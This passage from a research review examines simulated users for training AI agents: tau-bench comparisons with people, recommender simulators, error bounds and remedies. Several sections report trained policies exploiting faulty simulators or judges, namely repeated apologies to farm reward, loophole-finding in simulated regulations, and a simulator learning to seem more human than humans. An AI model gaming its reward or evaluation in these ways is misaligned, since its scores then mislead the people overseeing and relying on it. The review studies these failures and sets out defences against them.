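| How the agent trained | Editing score | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On fixed records of conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| With the uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
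| With the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

An agent trained with the uncalibrated simulator was worse at editing than an untrained one, although the reward was the editing score itself. It also wrote about 60% more text per conversation. The team attributes this to simulated users who accept bad edits or give away the answer, which lets an agent earn a high reward without learning to find out what the user wants.

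The benefit of calibration is less certain. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the same user the agent would face. The team calls these tests independent of the training simulator, which is hard to accept. The results show that an agent does better when its practice user resembles its test user, but not that either resembles a person. The gains over the next-best method were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

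Wang, Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a simulator's errors can distort an agent's total reward. In a conversation of *H* turns, with δ₁ as the simulator's error in the first turn and R as the largest possible reward per turn, the distortion is at most:

R × (*H*δ₁ + (*H* − 1)δ₂ + … + δ_H)

When every turn earns a reward, an error in the first turn counts *H* times because it can affect every later turn. If every turn has the same error δ, the limit is 28 × Rδ for seven turns and 105 × Rδ for fourteen, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the limit. In the team's own experiments, the reward came only at the end, and by the same reasoning, doubling the number of turns only doubles the limit.

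The theorem applies to one fixed policy, and its error terms are averages over the conversations that policy has with real users. Training changes those conversations. A simulator may be nearly perfect when a robot apologises once and badly wrong when it apologises six times, so designers cannot assume that δ measured before training will stay the same.

### Can a policy predict its simulator?

Some high scores do not come from a simulator's faults. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to write plans that would score well under 72 sets of simulated regulations. Another language model predicted each plan's outcome and scored it. The trained model found many loopholes, including some that real regulators had later closed. The researchers wanted to know whether it was exploiting the rules or the simulator.

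Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, in which one plan had scored well and the other had not. They showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked which plan the simulator would prefer. The model was right 53.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the higher-scoring plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it picked the first plan about 62% of the time, even though each plan appeared first equally often. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model could not reliably tell what the simulator would prefer, so its discoveries did not come simply from exploiting the simulator.

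This is some evidence against exploitation, but a policy can exploit its simulator without predicting the simulator's output. The robot in the plate example apologises six times because apologies earned more reward in training, not because it predicts how the blame model will respond. Language models may also be unable to report what they learned in training, much as the role-playing models that Mannekote and colleagues tested often acted differently from their own predictions.

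The researchers also had two annotators check the simulator's interpretation of each of 64 plans, and 89.8% of the annotators' judgements accepted it. That figure includes 18 plans in which the simulator had found no relevant actions, and both annotators accepted all 18 interpretations. Both accepted 74% of the other 46, which leaves more room for a policy to profit from misreadings. The simulator also modelled regulations, which are written down, unlike people's trust and blame.

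### Remedies and their limits

Zeng and colleagues' experiment supports training with more varied simulated users. As well as varying the temperature, they suggest using several language models, a range of personas, and users who sometimes interrupt. But variety helps only if the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose the household robot trains with many simulated owners, whose blame falls by 0.5 to 1.5 points with each apology. The average is still 1 point, so the robot still apologises four times. Simulators built on different language models may share mistakes too. For example, most of the models in the box-lifting studies judged failures by the force each contestant had used, whereas people cared more about effort.

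A designer can also keep one simulator out of training and stop training when the agent's score with that simulator starts to fall. In the retail tasks, this would have meant stopping the overfitted agent after 600 to 700 steps. The check takes little extra work, but it cannot detect a fault shared by the training simulator and the held-out one.

Another remedy is to fit an ensemble of human models and subtract a penalty from the reward when their predictions disagree. The experiments above did not test this, but the plate example shows how it could work. A straight line and a curve that levels off can both match the ratings for zero and one apology. For six apologies, the line predicts a blame of 0 and the curve predicts 4. If the designers add half the difference between the two predictions to their average, the predicted blame is 4, and the robot learns to apologise only once.

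If every model in the ensemble is a straight line, however, they will all be wrong in the same way. Suppose one line falls by 0.9 points per apology and another by 1.1. After the penalty, an apology is still worth about 0.9 points, more than the 0.8 for putting away a dish, so the robot apologises six times. Disagreement reveals only errors the models do not share, so designers need models with different shapes or different sources of data.

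Limits on drift, such as Virtual Taobao's penalty for large actions, keep the policy near behaviour that the human model has data on. For language models, designers usually penalise KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities for its replies differ from the original model's. Gandhi and colleagues used a weak penalty of this kind, but their models still fooled the judge. Liu and colleagues tried five strengths of the penalty in three of their simulated settings. The model found 70% of the known loopholes without the penalty and 67% to 73% with it. These were loopholes in rules rather than faults in a human model, but the result suggests that a general penalty on drift may not stop a policy from finding a particular trick.

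The limit also has to restrict the right thing. The robot's sixth apology is no larger or stranger than its first, so a limit on single actions like Taobao's would allow it. A limit of one apology per broken plate would work, but only a designer who already suspected the problem would think of it. Shi and colleagues note that a "similar policy means little improvement", so strict limits also rule out improvements along with tricks.

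The most direct remedy is to show people what the trained policy does, collect new ratings and refit the model. After the first round of training, the designers would ask people to rate a robot that apologises six times and find that average blame is still about 4. If they then refit the straight line, giving equal weight to the averages for zero, one and six apologies, each apology lowers predicted blame by only about 0.28 points, so the retrained robot never apologises. Its real reward is 2.0, much better than the earlier −0.8 but below the 2.2 it would get for apologising once. To close that gap, the designers would have to notice that blame does not fall in a straight line as apologies increase.

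Refitting also has to be repeated, because each new policy may exploit a new fault and because people change. When Shi and colleagues tested a policy trained on one day's data in simulators built from later data, its advantage shrank over time. With a simpler method of building the simulator, the policy did worse than random choice after a month. Designers can reduce the work by asking people only about behaviour that has become much more common in training, such as repeated apologies, because the model's errors now matter most there.

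## How dialogue and recommender research tested simulated users

Refitting a human model helps only if its designers can tell where it is wrong. Researchers who build dialogue systems, such as automated services for booking flights, have worked on this problem for decades. A report from the CLASSiC project, which studied spoken dialogue, traces interest in simulated users to the mid-1990s. Builders of conversational recommenders, which suggest films or products in a chat, have since faced the same problem.

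Dialogue and recommender researchers simulate users because a policy learns by trying new strategies, while records of past conversations contain only what earlier systems tried. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005) point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that the best strategy may not appear in the records. A simulated user can respond to any strategy, but someone then has to check its responses.

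Pietquin and Hastie (2013), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, found no commonly adopted way to evaluate simulated users. They warned that a simulator's quality strongly affects both the strategy a system learns and how good that strategy appears to be.

### Resemblance to recorded conversations

The easiest check is to compare simulated users with recorded ones. Schatzmann and colleagues fitted three simple user models to 90% of 697 recorded conversations between people and four travel-booking systems, and kept the rest for testing. The simplest model chose the user's next action based only on the system's last one, so its replies often made little sense in the wider conversation.

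For each system turn in the test conversations, the researchers compared the simulated reply with the real one. For example, the system might mishear Boston as Oslo and ask for the destination, and the real user might say no and repeat Boston. A simulated user who says no, repeats Boston and adds a destination would have a precision of 67%, because two of its three actions match the real user's, and a recall of 100%, because it reproduced both of the real user's actions.

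Scores like these favour simulators with too little variety. If 60% of users want a hotel and 40% don't, a simulator that always says yes matches the real answer 60% of the time. One that says yes 60% of the time, as real users do, matches it only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The first simulator scores better, but a system trained with it would never learn what to do when a user says no.

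Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also compared whole sets of conversations, including their length, how cooperative the users were, and how often and how quickly they reached their goals. These simple statistics were enough to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and none of the models reproduced the variety of real users. A simulator could match the average length exactly by ending every conversation after a fixed number of turns, and the researchers warn that even one that matched every statistic might not be realistic.

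A newer approach is to train a program to distinguish simulated users from real ones. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, and built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, such as to quit when overly annoyed. The second also saw the three most similar real conversations before each reply. They fine-tuned the third on the real conversations. They then trained a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation came from a real shopper.

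The discriminator was right about 99% of the time on new conversations. It gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being real, whichever simulator had produced them. A much simpler classifier that looked only at words and pairs of words was 92% accurate, so wording alone is usually enough to identify a simulated conversation. But this doesn't show that the differences matter. A simulated owner who writes "certainly" where real owners write "ok" could still be right about when people take a plate out of the robot's hands.

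All three scores were near zero, so the discriminator could not rank the simulators. Meshi and colleagues therefore trained more discriminators, each on a single simulator. The discriminator trained on the instructed shopper identified only 4% of the fine-tuned shopper's conversations as simulated, while the one trained on the fine-tuned shopper identified 96% of the instructed shopper's. The fine-tuned shopper apparently has fewer obvious faults.

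People can also act as the discriminator. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the Turing test with 360 participants, who read a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated, and picked the one they thought was real. They picked a fine-tuned simulator's replies 49% of the time in chats with AI assistants and 41% of the time in Reddit discussions. The team then trained the simulator further, using a reward from a language model that did the same task, and the figures rose to 57% and 50%.

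The ideal result is 50%, not 100%. If people pick the simulated reply 57% of the time, simulated replies differ from real ones in some way that people notice and mistake for a sign of a human author. The team had seen a stronger version of this in early training runs, where the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. They then capped the reward at a score of 5 on the judge's scale from 1 to 7. But a tie is 4, so the simulator still gets extra reward for seeming slightly more human than the person it imitates.

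Even if a simulator matched the recorded users perfectly, the match would cover only the situations in the records. Suppose every recorded system asked for one detail at a time. Two simulators might reproduce users' answers equally well, but when a system asks for five details at once, one predicts that the user gives all five and the other predicts that the user hangs up. The records contain no evidence about which is right. A system trained with the first simulator and rewarded for short conversations will learn to ask for everything at once, and real users may hang up on it.

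### Comparison with live users

Researchers can avoid relying on old records by having real and simulated users talk to the same new agent. In the benchmark tau-bench, an AI agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, by talking to a user and editing a database. A language model normally plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* gave that role to 451 people, in three groups that each covered all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models that talked to the same agent.

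The researchers combined the results into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores. Four of the scores compare behaviour, using measures such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If *M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the human figure, the score for one measure is:

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores about 48 on this measure. The two remaining scores compare how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The column for people shows how closely the human groups matched each other:

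| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (length, politeness, variety) | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information (how much the user gives, and when) | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification (doubts, questions, objections) | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors (anger, accusations, changes of plan) | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
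| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The largest gap is in communication style. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. People often gave details only when the agent asked, and some told it that a fee was ridiculous. Simulators tended to be wordy and polite, supplied their details early, and calmly tried something else when the agent made a mistake. This made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people, a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% with one of them.

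The index gives all six parts equal weight, which will rarely suit a particular use. A designer who cares only about completed tasks can ignore politeness that doesn't affect the outcome, and on outcomes DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly as close to people as the human groups were to each other. A designer who wants to use simulated ratings as a reward should look at the last part, where the gap is 23 points. (The human score of 97.4 is surprisingly high for people who rated separate conversations, so the real gap may be smaller.)

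GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. Its rating of its willingness to use the agent again was also 0.83 points higher than people's on a five-option scale. Willingness to use an agent again is close to what a trust rating measures, so a trust reward from this simulator would probably be too high as well.

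Four of the 31 models had been fine-tuned to imitate people, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for their roles. A simulator that was slightly incompetent but also too helpful could match the human success rate without resembling a person, because the two faults could offset each other.

The researchers also tried to fix GPT-5-mini by telling it to reveal details gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tried.

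An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Their agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The success rates with simulated users were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

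Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates with the two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who tested the agent only with the simulated user would not have learned that it served some customers much worse than others.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent never completed these tasks with the simulated user, but it completed 30.8% of them with American participants. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with the simulator and put it in the hardest group if all five runs failed. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks therefore probably ended up in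 the hardest group by chance, and even a perfect simulator would have underestimated the agent's success on them.

Averaged over the six levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate was 50% with the simulator, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2% with American participants. Switching simulators made a bigger difference than replacing the simulator with American participants. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could easily mistake that increase for an improvement in the agent.

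### Simulated shoppers who know too much

Recommender researchers have found similar faults. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated users tend to accept most film recommendations whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. *Concept* (2024), however, calls its simulated user a reliable alternative to people. Two human evaluators found that in only 7.44% of cases it accepted a film that clearly did not meet its preferences.

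These findings are compatible because the evaluators for *Concept* checked whether the simulator followed its own preferences, not whether real people would have accepted the same films. Real people may turn down a film that matches their stated tastes because they have already seen it or are not in the mood. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) proposes five tests for simulated users and describes them as necessary but not sufficient for representing real users.

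A more serious fault occurs when the simulator is given the right answer. In one common test, researchers choose a target film, tell the simulated user to look for it, and count how often the recommender finds it. A language model that has been given the title may mention it, or describe the film so closely that any search engine could find it. The recommender then scores well because the simulator gave away the answer. Lixi Zhu, Xiaowen Huang and Jitao Sang examined such simulators in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (2024), which Meshi and colleagues cite as evidence that such leaks inflate recommenders' scores.

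Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SimRec*, tried to prevent the leak by telling the simulator what the user needs but not which product counts as correct. A separate program checks each recommendation against a list of correct products, so an overly agreeable simulator cannot raise the recommender's score just by saying yes. After training with this simulator, the recommender's final suggestion was correct 24.1% of the time on one set of shopping tasks, up from 21.2%. But the tests also used simulated users, so the result does not show that real shoppers would get better recommendations.

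Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RecUserSim*, compared a simulator's ratings with human ones for a real product, Huawei's Celia Food Assistant. The simulator rated a demo version and an online version. Six people used the same criteria to rate 100 conversations from each version. These are the average ratings, with GPT-4o as the simulator's language model:

| Quality | Simulator, demo | Simulator, online | People, demo | People, online |
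|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | 3.30 | 3.96 | 2.16 | 3.81 |
| Language | 4.71 | 4.89 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Recommendations | 2.04 | 2.59 | 2.06 | 3.53 |

The team says that the two sets of ratings generally align. Both the simulator and people rated the online version higher on all three qualities, but comparing only two versions is a weak test. For actions and recommendations, the simulator's ratings improved only about 40% as much as people's did. If its ratings were used in a reward alongside something measured correctly, such as speed, these improvements would count for less than half of what they should. The team also found that simulators built on different language models mostly agreed about which recommenders chose better actions, but this does not show that people would agree with them.

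For *A Literature Review on Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) screened 447 published articles on conversational recommenders and found only 11 that directly addressed simulation. They found that researchers had still not agreed on how to evaluate these recommenders, and concluded that simulated users cannot yet directly replace real ones. One reason is that language models, which they call "cognitive supermen", can draw on far more knowledge than ordinary shoppers.

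The reviewers nevertheless call simulation the most promising way forward, and the prices they quote help explain why. One well-known dataset was collected from people at $1 per conversation. For another dataset, a language model generated 47,600 conversations for $750, about 1.6 cents each.

### Agents the simulator has never met

A simulator used for training has to respond to behaviour that nobody has recorded yet. Meshi and colleagues tested this by sending about a fifth of their shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant and the rest to a good one. The bad assistant misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched a catalogue using incomplete descriptions. Real shoppers reported more frustration and confusion, and less satisfaction, with the bad assistant.

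The researchers then gave the simulators conversations with the good assistant only, and had them talk to the bad one. They compared the change in the simulators' behaviour with the change in real shoppers'. They call this counterfactual validation, because it tests whether a simulator can predict what people would do with an assistant missing from its data.

Like real shoppers, the simulator that saw examples and the fine-tuned one became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations. The simulator with only written instructions adapted less realistically. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction, from the bad assistant to the good one. They had too few conversations with the bad assistant to fine-tune a simulator, but the simulator that saw examples still did better than the one with only instructions.

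The discriminator had identified all three simulators almost every time, yet two of them predicted the effect of a worse assistant fairly well. The second result is more useful for training, because a designer needs to know how people's reactions change when the agent's behaviour changes, and a simulator can predict that even if it doesn't write like a person.

However, the test used only one bad assistant, and its faults were obvious. Training is more likely to produce an agent that flatters people or keeps apologising. A harder test would use an assistant that shoppers might like at first and later regret using. Meshi and colleagues also did not train a recommender with any of their simulators, so they could not say how realistic a simulator has to be for training to work.

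Their measure of frustration also has a weakness. The researchers used a language model to estimate how the shopper felt in each simulated conversation. When they compared the model's estimates for real conversations with what shoppers had reported just after each task, Kendall's rank correlation was only 0.17 for both satisfaction and frustration.

Human raters who read the same conversations did no better, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.12. But they agreed fairly well with the language model, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.49. People and language models who read a conversation apparently form similar impressions of how the shopper feels, and those impressions are often wrong.

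### Training with one user and testing with another

The most direct way to test a simulated user is to train an agent with it and then evaluate the agent with a different user. Schatzmann's group tried this for spoken dialogue in 2005 and found that a strategy could do well with the crude simulator used to train it but fail with a more sophisticated one. Overfitting in the LOGIGEN experiments likewise appeared only when a different language model played the user. In both cases, the second user was also a simulator.

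*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* also included human participants. The researchers trained copies of the same small language model as assistants and changed only the simulated user. In the simplest version, a larger model played a user with a given aim, such as rewriting a text concisely. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned that larger model on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. After each simulated conversation of up to five turns, two language models that knew the user's aim scored the assistant, and the average score was its reward.

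The researchers then tested each assistant with several simulators, including a second fine-tuned one that none of the assistants had met. They also asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The simulator rows show average scores out of 100. The last row shows how often people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one:

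| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People | not applicable | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing simulator had no measurable effect in tests with people. The 95% interval for its 50.6% result is 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small benefit or a small harm is possible. People clearly preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator, both to the untrained assistant and to the one trained against the role-playing simulator (57.3%).

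The researchers suggest that testing an assistant with several simulators can be a practical substitute for testing it with people. Their figures only partly support this. The tests with other simulators identified the better of the two trained assistants, but the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator still gained 12 points with each of the fine-tuned simulators. A designer who saw only those scores would have expected people to notice an improvement. One possible reason for the gain is that the language models that scored these tests had also supplied the reward in training, so the assistant may have learned to score well with those models as well as to satisfy the simulated user.

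The researchers also compared the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, with different language models as judges. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the simulator real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and giving it random personalities raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. Using a bigger model as the role-playing simulator made no significant difference, but fine-tuning a bigger model significantly raised the win rate, from 67.9% with a simulator of 7 billion parameters to 75.0% with one of 32 billion.

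The benefit probably depends on the task. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or programming. Every task in the human study involved writing, so 58.1% may be near the most that such training can achieve. The human study also left out the assistants trained with improved role-playing simulators, which might have done better than the one trained with the simplest.

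Fine-tuning on real users does not always help, either. UserLM-8B, another model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, had a User-Sim Index of 62.0 on tau-bench, well below many ordinary prompted language models. It is a small model, and it was trained on open-ended chats rather than on conversations with customers who must follow detailed instructions. The fine-tuned shopper in *ConvApparel* did well after training on data from people shopping for clothes. Real data seems to help most when it comes from the kind of interaction the simulator has to imitate.

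### What carries over to trust and blame

Designers of trust and blame models could borrow several of these tests. For counterfactual validation, the designers of the household robot could collect ratings for a quiet robot and a talkative one, fit the trust model only to the quiet robot's ratings, and check whether it predicts how ratings change for the talkative one. This would require one extra group of participants. Small formulas may be unable to make the prediction at all. The trust model for the table-clearing robot has separate coefficients for each outcome, so a version fitted only to successes could not predict how a failure affects trust. A prompted language model would always produce a prediction, and the test would show whether it was accurate.

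A simulated robot owner can have the same kind of leak as the simulated users in recommender research. If the owner's prompt includes the robot's real success rate with glasses, the simulated owner may step in at the right moments. Training with this owner gives the robot no incentive to warn people about its weaknesses, so real owners would discover them only when it broke a glass.

The main difficulty is the lack of data on real behaviour. The simulator fine-tuned on WildChat and the Virtual Taobao simulator learned from huge records of what people did, but most trust and blame models use ratings from a few dozen to a few hundred people. Those ratings are enough to estimate a few coefficients, but probably not to fine-tune a language model that responds realistically to a new robot.

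Dialogue and recommender researchers can also often check a simulated user against a definite outcome, such as a purchase or a correctly changed booking. There is no such agreed record for trust or blame. The closest equivalent for trust is reliance, which Wang and Hu used in their audit of language models, but reliance is only loosely linked to the trust people report.

Even a definite record may not show what users think. In the tau-bench study, people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. In 33% of those it marked as successes, they judged that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of these people may have been unaware of a mistake in the database, and the benchmark has known faults. But an owner who wrongly believes that the robot has done the job will trust it more, so a trust model has to predict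 that belief as well as whether the job was done.

The shoppers' own reports in *ConvApparel* suggest a partial solution, which is to promptly ask the people involved. A trust model that agrees with observers who watched a video may have learned only the observers' shared assumptions about the owner. A blame model fitted to observers' ratings may likewise poorly predict whether an owner will forgive the robot.

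Blame is also harder to study because the events that prompt it are rare. A shopping site can compare two policies on thousands of purchases in a day, but a good household robot might break a plate only twice a year. If 20% of owners return the robot after a breakage under one policy and 15% do under another, researchers would need roughly 900 breakages under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two breakages per household a year, they would have to follow about 900 households for a year, half under each policy.
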